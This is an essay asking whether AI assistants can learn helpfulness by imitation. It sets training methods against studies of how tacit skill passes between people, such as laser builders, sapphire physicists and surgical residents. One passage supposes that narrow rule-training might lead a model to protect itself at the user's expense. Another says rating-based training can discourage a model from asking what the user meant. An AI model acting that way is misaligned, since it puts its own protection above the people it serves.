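# Can helpfulness be learned by imitation when good assistance relies on tacit judgment?

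## What would it mean to copy a good helper?

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions in a set of recorded examples. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants, and people have long learned trades in a similar way, by watching and copying someone competent. Helping is awkward to learn this way because a good helper relies on tacit knowledge, which shows in skilled action or judgment but which its holder has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. The helper also adjusts that judgment to what another person is trying to achieve. Sociologists have studied how apprentices acquire such skill, and machine-learning researchers have compared assistants that copy helpers with assistants that work out what the person wants. Both kinds of research are relevant to whether copying a helper's behavior is enough to acquire the helper's judgment.

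A government minister asks her aide for "something on the port dispute" by the next morning, without saying whether she wants a short note or a full file. If she will be taking two questions from reporters, she needs one page that she can read in the car. If she will be arguing over a lease with the port's owners, she needs the contract, the history, the figures and the weak points in her own position. An experienced aide can usually tell which she needs from small clues, such as who else is invited, how she phrased the request, and what she crossed out and sent back last month. Sometimes the clues aren't enough, and the aide asks. An aide who tried to write down how to make these judgments would give sound advice but leave out most of what goes into them.

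The minister is the principal, the person whose goals the helper serves. Her purpose for the briefing is the hidden goal, often written θ, which the helper has to infer from requests, actions and corrections. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" in nearly the same sense, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Much of its account of helpfulness concerns what a request leaves out. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for a smoother essay probably does not want new arguments. A programmer who asks for one repair wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention the other bugs it notices. The same programmer would be annoyed to get the code back in a different programming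 language, but would never have thought to forbid it.

### The act, the rule and the responsiveness

Suppose a newcomer joins the minister's office and learns by copying the experienced aide. The most obvious thing to copy is what the aide does. The aide sent a one-page note, so the newcomer sends one-page notes. The newcomer can copy the format very well, even putting the figure that reporters will ask about in the first line, but a one-page note will still be useless when the minister needs the file.

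The newcomer might instead copy a rule that summarizes the acts, such as providing a note before press appearances and a file before negotiations. A rule covers days that nobody has recorded. Askell and colleagues also grant that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But a rule can fail in situations its author did not foresee. A televised committee hearing is a kind of press appearance, but a single page would leave the minister unprepared for it. For Claude, Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment, partly for this reason and partly because they think a model can learn more from a narrow rule than the behavior it prescribes. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does not serve the person, might develop a broader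 disposition to protect itself at the person's expense. They present this as a risk, based on their current understanding of training, and not as a measured result.

Or the newcomer might acquire the aide's responsiveness. A helper is responsive if the helper's actions would change appropriately when the evidence about the principal's goal changed. We can test this by keeping the request, the subject and the deadline the same and changing one piece of evidence about what the briefing is for, such as adding the port's lawyer to the invitation. A responsive aide prepares the file, or asks. We then change something with no bearing on the goal, such as the color of the minister's folder, and the aide's choice should stay the same. This second check rules out an aide who picks notes or files at random, since that aide's choices would also change often. The test refers to evidence about the goal,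 not the goal itself. If the minister privately decides to turn a courtesy call into a negotiation and gives no sign of it, even the best aide will bring the wrong papers, but this is not a failure of responsiveness.

Two aides can behave identically on every recorded day and still base their decisions on different things. Suppose Mara and Tobias each prepare a briefing for the same minister on the same 120 days. Her engagements at home are all speeches and openings, which call for notes, and her trips abroad are all negotiations, which call for a file. Mara decides what to prepare by considering what the minister has to do, while Tobias checks whether there is a flight in the calendar. Their briefings match on all 120 days. Then the minister flies abroad for a state funeral. Mara writes half a page with the names of the family and the correct form of condolence, and Tobias delivers two hundred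 pages on bilateral trade.

Inspecting their 120 choices could not have distinguished Mara from Tobias, and another 120 days of the same kind would not have helped. A single day on which the flight and the minister's purposes pointed to different choices would have been enough. Tobias need not be lazy. He may sincerely believe that he is serving the minister's purposes and be unable to say that he bases his choices on flights. His habit would then be as tacit as Mara's judgment, so a skill can be hard to put into words and still be unresponsive to the purposes it is meant to serve.

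A skeptic could reply that Mara also follows a rule, just a longer one that includes the meeting's purpose among its conditions. That may be true, but the test works either way, because it checks what a helper's actions depend on, not what goes on in the helper's head. A copy that passes across the range of purposes a principal might have has acquired responsiveness, however it did so. We can therefore test a machine without first settling whether machines understand anything. But nobody can test every purpose, so a copy that passes on a sample may still fail on a case left out.

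### Learning from examples and learning from scores

In machine learning, the newcomer is a program that learns from demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes these as sequences of pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and the action *a* that an expert took in it. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a scripted controller or another trained system, and the pairs don't record how the expert decided what to do. For the briefing, a demonstration would consist of the minister's message, the document sent in reply, and anything else someone saved, which may not include the scraps of information the aide relied on.

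A policy is a way of acting, written as a function π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, treat a language model as a policy whose situation is the user's prompt and whose action is the entire response. Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, adjusts the policy until it predicts the demonstrator's actions well. Given *M* recorded pairs, training searches for the policy that minimizes

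−(1/*M*) Σ log π(*a*ⱼ | *s*ⱼ),

an average penalty that is small when the policy assigns high probability to what the demonstrator did. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is behavior cloning applied to a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. The demonstrations are example responses, which people or stronger models write.

If Mara and Tobias were policies, they would incur the same penalty on the 120 days, so the formula would not favor either one. Which of them a learner came to resemble would depend on other things, such as what it had learned earlier and which cue was easier to pick up.

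*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, concludes that imitation can teach what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge. On this view, the model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good or what to do when no example fits. That conclusion is too strong, because although the formula does not reward a learner for finding the reason, it does not prevent the learner from finding it. If the record had included a few funerals abroad, a policy that tracked the purpose of the trip would have predicted the demonstrator better than one that tracked flights. How often real demonstrations include such cases is an empirical question. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, some applications need an exact copy and others only a similar outcome, but in neither case is the learner generally expected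 to outdo the expert. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also counts inverse reinforcement learning as imitation. In this family of methods, the learner tries to recover the goal behind the expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues note that developers of language models seldom use it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples. The system acts, a person or program grades the result with a number called the reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. This method doesn't require an example of a good briefing, but it does require someone who can tell a good briefing from a bad one.

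### Where imitation enters the training of current assistants

Few developers publish a complete training recipe, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which follows six open language models through every stage. The largest began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), here over 15.1 trillion tokens of text. Most of a model's knowledge and general command of language come from this stage. Pretraining uses the same arithmetic as behavior cloning, although most of the text doesn't record anyone helping anyone. The team then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including recorded runs of AI agents, so demonstrations of assistance entered training well before the stage called fine-tuning.

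The team then used reward to train five separate versions of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following. Each version attempted the same task many times, a verifier scored the attempts, and training made attempts scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. The knowledge-work tasks are closest to the minister's briefing: the model builds a document in a workspace, and another language model grades it against the criteria for that task. Early in this training, 73.3 percent of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 90.7 percent of tasks. By the end, the figures were 89.3 and 98.1 percent. Most of the gain came from succeeding more reliably at tasks the model could already do occasionally, and a smaller part came from tasks on which all 32 attempts had failed.

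Reward can also teach a judgment that would be laborious to demonstrate. The team used it to train the model to admit ignorance, without having to write out what doubt looks like. On factual questions with a known answer, a correct reply earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.25, so answering earned more on average than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right was above one in four. On questions the model should decline, the admission earned 1 and any attempt to answer earned 0.

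After merging the five versions, the team returned to imitation with a round of SFT aimed at the remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats for agent work. This round took 8.6 of the 13.3 days the team spent on post-training, the work that follows the long stages of text prediction. The order can vary. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that needed SFT before reinforcement learning because its output was initially too malformed to grade.

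Many of the demonstrators behind *K2-Horizon* were language models, and copying them caused a problem that Tobias's colleagues would recognize. Two of these models often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level, as though following an instruction about length, when the example contained no such instruction. In one snapshot of the data, 9.2 percent of examples had this flaw. The team now rejects them, reasoning that a model trained on them would learn to react to instructions its user never gave.

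Commercial developers describe a similar process in less detail. Anthropic (2026) pretrained Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, on a mixture that included text from other models, then post-trained it into an assistant whose behavior should match the company's constitution. Anthropic also has workers choose between responses to improve its models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution both to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, so one text can supply both examples to copy and a standard for scoring.

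Training on scores introduces its own distortions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to make a general assistant. RLHF rewards the responses that human raters prefer. *AssistanceZero* argues that because the aim is a single highly rated response, training discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. An aide who learned from such ratings would be more likely to send the minister an impressive file than to ask her which one she wanted.

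### Methods and systems

A planning assistant estimates the principal's hidden goal from requests, actions and corrections, then chooses the action it expects to serve that goal best. That action may be asking a question. Laidlaw and colleagues built such an assistant using a model of helping called an assistance game. It helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing in advance which house the player has in mind.

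The question here is what a training method can teach, and developers can train one system both to imitate and to plan. The planning assistant in Minecraft needs a human model to predict how the player will act, and the most effective models that Laidlaw and colleagues found combine search with imitation of people. Conversely, a language model that has imitated many helpers may have learned how they work out what someone wants. If a finished assistant sends the minister the right briefing, that success is not enough to tell which part of its training was responsible. To credit imitation, researchers would have to vary the demonstrations while keeping the rest of the training fixed, then test the system on a case like the funeral, where the flight points to one briefing and the purpose to the other.

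## How do people acquire skills that nobody can write down?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that we can pick out a friend's face among a thousand, yet usually cannot say which features we went by. Polanyi added that police help witnesses communicate a good deal about a face by giving them pictures of noses and mouths to choose from. The witnesses still cannot say how they match the pictures to their memory.

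The claim concerns only what the skilled person can say, so somebody else might still discover the rule behind the skill. Polanyi supplied such a rule for cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who begins to fall steers toward the side of the fall, and for a given lean the radius of the curve has to grow with the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and hearing it does not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, since a person has to know how to apply even a written rule. But he thought tacit knowledge could be passed on. In his account, an apprentice who watches a master and tries to do the same picks up the rules of the craft without noticing, including some that the master does not know. This is an argument for imitation, and sociologists who watched people learning such crafts found it partly right.

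### Building a laser from journal articles

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. Other laboratories had tried to get more power by raising the gas pressure, but none had got much past half an atmosphere. At higher pressures, the current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

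The sociologist Harry Collins studied how this ability spread. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two were government laboratories, one of them for defense. Collins found them in the summer of 1971 by asking each one who else was working on the problem, and he found no others when he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country. He interviewed members of all seven at length, saw their equipment, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

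Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had first visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved a long stay. Builders often came home from a visit, failed, and had to call or visit again. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a working laser of its own, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

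The articles left out details such as the length of a wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), someone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire from it to the laser's top electrode was long. A longer wire has more inductance, meaning it opposes sudden changes in current more strongly, and this one had too much for the laser to work. People who had been to a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. They could do this by copying the layout, without understanding inductance.

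Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group roughed out the shapes with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

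Copying a working laser did not always succeed either. One British group outside the study built what they thought was an exact copy of one, but it failed. They could not explain why and gave up.

Some of these failures had more to do with rivalry than with tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Some physicists answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss what he needed. Collins's accounts of the articles also differ. In the Physics Today interview he remembers "very good information in the journals," but in 1974 he judged that the early articles did little more than claim priority. If the articles were thin, we can learn little from the builders' failures about what full instructions could have done. By 1974 one American laboratory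 was trying to build a laser from a much fuller article, with scale drawings and part numbers. Its first step was to telephone the authors, and Collins did not yet know the outcome. He also warned that he had picked a field likely to show the effect, because it was new and much of its knowledge was embodied in visible apparatus.

### Three weeks with a Russian physicist

Collins later followed a case in which success came as a number. The quality factor of a crystal, Q, measures how long it goes on ringing after something sets it vibrating. Physicists define it as 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in one cycle. If the crystal vibrates *f* times a second, its swing shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size after

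τ = Q / (π*f*)

seconds. The small sapphire crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. A team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸, which makes τ about 53 minutes. For some twenty years nobody outside Moscow measured much above 5 × 10⁷, or less than seven minutes. The difference mattered to physicists designing detectors for gravitational waves, because mirrors with a high Q add less noise.

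*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally got a reading in the Russian range. In the summer of 1998, some of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group worked alone for three more weeks with a crystal Checkhov had left behind, tried 20 ways of hanging it, and got no higher than 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and with no Russian present.

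Much of what the Glasgow group learned was how to hang the crystal, since friction at the thread or the clamp drains energy and makes the measured Q too low. The group had been using steel piano wire, in lengths like those planned for full-size detectors. Checkhov used fine silk and made the suspension as short as he could, so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He spent half as long pumping out the air and saved the best vacuum for the final run, which left time for more attempts. The Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a reading that came up several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would keep changing the settings by tiny amounts for days before he believed it.

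The Russians had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but there are hardly any words for how much to use. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. One Glasgow physicist learned to judge the amount from the look of the thin band it left on the sapphire. Checkhov also greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried this, found that only some of them had the right kind of skin, and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

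Collins distinguishes five kinds of unspoken knowledge that a visit can pass on, a list he later reworked into a broader taxonomy:

- Concealed knowledge is what experts keep to themselves or journals have no room to print.
- Mismatched salience arises when the expert does not realize that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or feeling but not in words or pictures.
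- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although the expert does not know it. The visitor picks it up, and neither of them notices.
- Uncognized knowledge is the kind we use to speak our native language grammatically without knowing how. Collins leaves open whether anyone could ever spell it out.

The length of the suspension was a case of mismatched salience, or perhaps concealment. The Russians had published a diagram showing a very short suspension, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic. The right amount of grease was partly ostensive knowledge. Collins saw no sign that the last kind of knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the general language of physics.

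So much of this knowledge could have been written down, even though it wasn't. Collins proposes that experimenters report how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes, which would have shown the Glasgow group that it needed to be patient. His argument is also partly circular. He defines tacit knowledge as what personal contact can pass on and documents cannot, or so far have not, so the case cannot independently show that tacit knowledge needs contact. Contact was probably not the only way to get the result, either, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian measurement using tungsten wire.

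### Small tasks in real work

Checkhov's hosts were already accomplished physicists. Most apprentices start with far less skill and learn over years while doing work that somebody needs. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. A newcomer's participation is legitimate because the others accept them as a future member of the trade, and peripheral because their first tasks are limited and mistakes do little harm. Lave and Wenger drew on studies of midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, navigators in the US Navy, supermarket butchers and members of Alcoholics Anonymous.

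The tailors' apprentices learned to make clothes roughly in reverse. They began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, moved on to sewing the pieces together, and learned to cut the cloth last. Handling nearly finished garments taught them how a garment fits together, and sewing the pieces taught them why each was cut to its shape. The order also limited beginners to mistakes they could unpick, such as a bad hem, and kept them from the most expensive one, a bad cut that ruins the cloth. In Yucatán, a girl from a family of midwives ran errands and overheard talk of difficult births long before she helped at one, and nobody thought of this as teaching.

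A real job is not enough to teach an apprentice the trade. Some supermarkets put apprentice butchers to work at the wrapping machine, where they were useful immediately but practiced the wrong task and could not watch experienced butchers cut meat and copy them. Lave and Wenger offered their idea as a way of analyzing learning, not as a teaching method, and they did not measure how much any one part of an apprenticeship contributes.

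### Surgeons who mostly watched

Robotic surgery created nearly the opposite problem for residents (doctors training in a specialty), who can watch a lot but do little. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands in the patient, so residents take part throughout. With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon controls four mechanical arms from a console about 15 feet away and can do nearly everything alone. The resident either clears smoke and fluid at the bedside or watches from a second console.

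Matt Beane compared the two kinds of training in *Shadow Learning* (2018). He observed open and robotic operations at five hospitals over two years, then conducted interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. At those 13, he gathered information from senior surgeons and from trainees the surgeons rated as high-performing or average, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), SurgRob's reprint of an article by Beane. The reprint lists a total of 94 operations and 478 hours observed. Beane gives larger figures in two other articles, "hundreds" of procedures in one and close to a thousand hours in the other.

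Residents learned open surgery well by gradually taking part in operations. Beane reported in Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) that they generally spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic surgery. The practice they did get was also worse. A resident who fumbles in open surgery keeps working beside the surgeon, but on the robot the surgeon can take the controls away completely. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) quotes a resident who compared this to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap." Most residents never became competent with the robot, yet all of them finished training legally allowed to use it.

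The few who became competent relied on three practices, which Beane calls shadow learning because they went against the norms of the profession and happened out of sight. Some specialized in robotics very early, giving up some general training. Some rehearsed with simulators and recordings; one watched an hour-long video about 200 times. Others found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. According to Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, residents from strong urology programs rotated into departments whose senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons were less able to spot poor technique and more willing to hand over the controls.

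Watching helped only up to a point, partly because of the choice of videos. Surgeons had published many of them as especially good examples of a procedure, so nothing went wrong in them. Even the best surgeons sometimes nick a small blood vessel and have to seal it before carrying on, but a resident who has seen only smooth operations has never seen this done. Senior surgeons told Beane that the simulators also included too few of the ways one problem leads to another.

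The shift to robotic surgery doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because residents at a console lost sight of the surgeon as well as the chance to operate. In open surgery, as *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out, they can see exactly where the surgeon places each finger, while robotic trainees cannot see the surgeon's movements at all. Cause and effect are also hard to separate among the successful residents, because senior surgeons gave more console time to those who could already operate well and who might have succeeded under any arrangement.

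A similar split appeared in office work closer to the minister's briefing. Beane describes Callen Anthony's research on an investment bank where junior analysts increasingly pulled financial reports from software and passed them to senior partners. The partners then worked out what a company was worth. One group ignored the new practice and did the analysis together. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned how to manage a whole valuation, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that were billions of dollars apart.

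### Which ingredients does copying supply?

Five ingredients recur in these cases. Observation is seeing how the expert does the work, and practice is doing it oneself. Correction is any sign that an attempt has gone wrong, whether from a person or from the work itself. Shared purpose means the learner knows what result the expert is after and wants it too. Access to the expert means the learner can ask questions and show the expert unfinished work. The table compares four groups of human learners with a program that learns by behavior cloning.

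| Learner | Observation | Practice | Correction | Shared purpose | Access to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser builders with only articles | None | Yes | The laser fails but gives no reason | Yes | No |
| Glasgow physicists with Checkhov | Close, for three weeks | Yes | From the reading and from Checkhov | Yes | Yes |
| Residents in open surgery | Close, including the hands | Long and guided | While they keep working | Yes | Yes |
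| Residents in robotic surgery | Of the operation, not the hands | Often only minutes | Loss of the controls | Yes | Limited |
| Program that learns by behavior cloning | Of whatever someone recorded | Predicting recorded actions | Mismatch with the recorded action | Only as far as the record reveals it | No |

None of these studies varied one ingredient while keeping the others the same. Collins's laser study covered seven British laboratories and the sapphire study essentially one group, and in both, the people who could watch an expert could also question one. Pinch (2013), a sociologist who has also written with Collins, asks whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions. Fieldwork is a good way to find out what might matter, because fieldworkers can notice details that no survey would have asked about, such as a greased thread or a misplaced capacitor. Measuring how much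 each ingredient matters would take an experiment, such as one that randomly assigned residents to extra hours of watching or the same number of extra hours at the console. Some hospitals now provide console practice, and a resident at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, called the class there "low stakes."

Behavior cloning clearly supplies observation. The program's predictions are also attempts, in a sense, and training corrects them. But the next situation comes from the recording, so the program never has to cope with the results of its own mistake. On-policy training tries to close this gap by using situations the program itself produces. The resident with the video was in a similar position. After 200 viewings he could presumably have predicted the surgeon's every move, but he would still not have seen anyone repair a nicked vessel.

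Observation can teach more than this suggests. It is well suited to unrecognized knowledge because a copier can pick up a habit that the expert would never have thought to mention. Anyone who copied the whole layout of a working laser also copied the short wire. A single example does not show which of its features matter, but several different ones can. A builder who had seen lasers work with machined electrodes, filed ones and the banister rail would have known that the shape need not be exact. Human apprentices see few experts, while developers can give a program demonstrations from thousands. The program may therefore learn from variety some of what Glasgow had to learn from Checkhov, if the recordings capture that variety, including the failures and repairs.

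Helping also lacks the clear test of success that made the laser easier to learn. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so no builder needed an expert to say whether it worked. He contrasted it with early gravitational wave detectors, which physicists could not check by looking because they disagreed about whether the detectors should be registering anything. A briefing is somewhere in between. The minister may notice that she has the wrong papers, but she may also get through the meeting without learning what a better file would have done for her, and then nobody corrects the aide.

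The laser builders, the Glasgow physicists and the surgical residents also knew what they were trying to produce, and that goal stayed the same from day to day. A newcomer in the minister's office has to work out what each request is for. The midwives and the bank analysts do work closer to this, but nobody tested whether they adjusted what they did when a client's purpose changed.

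## Which kinds of tacit knowledge require taking part in a practice?

The laser builders did not know that their wire had to be short, and the Glasgow physicists did not know how much grease to put on their thread. One sentence of instruction would have solved the first problem, but probably not the second. Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), according to what keeps people from making it explicit. A learner may be able to acquire some kinds from a record of what experts did, but others only by taking part in the practice.

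Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but incidental reasons keep it unspoken. It includes the concealed knowledge and the mismatched salience of the sapphire study. The minister's aide may know that small print makes her carsick but never have mentioned it because nobody asked. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do even though we can't say how, as with Polanyi's cyclists. A carer who helps a frail man out of his chair uses it to feel when to take his weight. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. If the minister asks for a "frank" letter to a colleague in another department, the aide has to know how frank one minister can be with another before the letter becomes an insult. That depends on the two departments and their recent quarrels, and it may have changed in recent months.

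In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins holds that people can in principle make the first two kinds explicit. They can state relational knowledge a piece at a time, and he counts building a machine that does a job as one way of making the knowledge behind it explicit. He says nobody can do this for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee," meaning that small steps from current knowledge would not get us there. He does not rule out that some genius will one day explain it.

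The three kinds usually come mixed together. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks that judging whether the loaf is close enough to what it should be takes collective knowledge. Relational knowledge also looks just like the other kinds to a newcomer, who has to spend time with the expert to learn it. It never runs out because, as Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne point out, people are already inventing other practices while they write down a new one (Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*).

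### Salutes and greetings

In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1999) draw a related distinction between mimeomorphic actions, which people do not expect to vary with the social context, and polimorphic actions, which they do. Swinging a golf club is mimeomorphic, and writing a love letter is polimorphic. Collins and Thorne compare a salute with a greeting. A soldier who repeats the movements of a salute has saluted again, but someone who greets everyone in exactly the same way will sooner or later seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

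The physical difficulty of an action does not determine whether learning it requires taking part in a practice. *Ways of going on*, which applies the distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions to medicine, holds that some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated to mechanize, even though people can sometimes learn them away from the practice. On this account, people can master polimorphic actions only through socialization, the process by which they become members of a society or group.

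Much of an aide's work is mimeomorphic or close to it. Numbering the pages of a file, converting a price from dollars to euros and checking a quotation against the original should give the same result whoever the file is for. Choosing what goes into the file and deciding whether to interrupt the minister with a question are polimorphic. The aide shows care by asking the question at nine in the morning in the minister's office, but if the aide asked it in the same words in front of the port's owners, they would conclude that the minister had not prepared.

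An action can be responsive without being polimorphic. For example, an aide can serve a minister's changing goals by following a rule that anyone could write down, such as giving prices in the currency of the country the minister is visiting. Copying is harder when an action is polimorphic, meaning that the right response also depends on what a community would accept. An organization can change which actions are polimorphic. If a ministry decides to acknowledge every letter in the same words, and the public comes to accept this, a machine can exactly copy an action that used to take judgment.

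### Learning a practice by talking about it

If people acquire collective knowledge only by taking part, we need to know what counts as taking part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies that let them experience the world as we do. Collins disagreed. There would be no language of tennis if nobody could play, but he thinks someone who has never held a racket can learn what it is to play by talking to players. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which is enough fluency in the language of a practice to make sound technical judgments, without the ability to do it. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

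Collins and Evans also put forward a deliberately bold version, the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with as much interactional expertise as possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in a test using only language. In one such test, color-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about color, passed as people with normal color vision. In 2007 Collins and Evans tested blind people pretending to be sighted, expecting the hypothesis to fail somewhere, and were surprised when it did not. They now think it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth that affect early brain development. The hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove, because a person who fails may have had too little conversation, and a person who passes may have learned from something besides talk.

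Collins also tested whether he could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist himself. He had first interviewed physicists in the field in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops, though he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), one physicist set seven technical questions, which a second physicist in the field and Collins each answered in writing. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, as he explained in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*.

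Collins ran a larger version in 2015, after several years of attending only about one meeting a year. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. The table gives the average totals from each group of markers.

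| Answers by | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists judged Collins to be close to a specialist and the other physicists to be little better than the social scientists. The best of those physicists had relied on seminars, papers read for committees and semi-popular articles. Some exposure to the field therefore seems to have helped trained scientists much less than years of conversation helped Collins, but the evidence is only suggestive because the test compared one person like him with three astronomers. The two social scientists with no connection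 to the subject could hardly tell the groups apart. Raters like them could not have taught anyone the difference, which is a problem for any training method that relies on ratings.

The tests show that a person can acquire good judgment about a practice without performing it. They don't quite show that talk alone is enough, since Collins also visited laboratories and saw the equipment. He could also question the physicists and argue with them, and they could correct him. In the tests, he answered questions that others had chosen, whereas an aide often has to notice which question needs asking. Still, the result is encouraging for assistants that work in words. The minister's aide mostly reads, talks and writes, so talking well about the work is closer to doing it than it would be in a laboratory.

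Interactional expertise fades without contact. In 2015 Collins thought physicists had given the wrong reason for putting a future detector underground. He remembered moving air as the main source of disturbing changes in gravity, the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more. A short conversation could have fixed gaps like this, but relearning whom to trust would take years. When physicists detected gravitational waves that September, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who wrote the emails he saved from the first two days, and he could no longer tell how seriously to take many of their arguments. An aide back from two years abroad could likewise read every memo and not know which arguments to take seriously.

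### Why reading everything may not be enough

Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that learning from the internet is not socialization, even though language models train on far more text about gravitational waves than any sociologist could read. Children learn to speak and to tell right from wrong in a family, then pick up more specialized skills at school, and later learn the ways of an occupation. A language model has no such early upbringing, and its developers try to correct its values afterward. Collins grants that his theory is in one way a "friend" of recent AI, because it gives language such a large part in socialization. Earlier programs followed rules that programmers had drawn out of experts, while neural networks learn from language itself and can keep up as it changes.

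Collins and Thorne add that much of what specialists know is not yet in print. New scientific ideas begin mostly in conversation within small groups of experts, so a model that learns from text encounters them late. In their example, Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design, in which light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called it "professionally done" and praised its clear figures, but they all decided not to pursue it. When Collins asked why, they mentioned its style, an unfamiliar journal and author, the author's thin record, a small circle of people citing one another, and the feel of a crank attack on relativity. One of them knew that judging papers this way risked missing an unknown Einstein.

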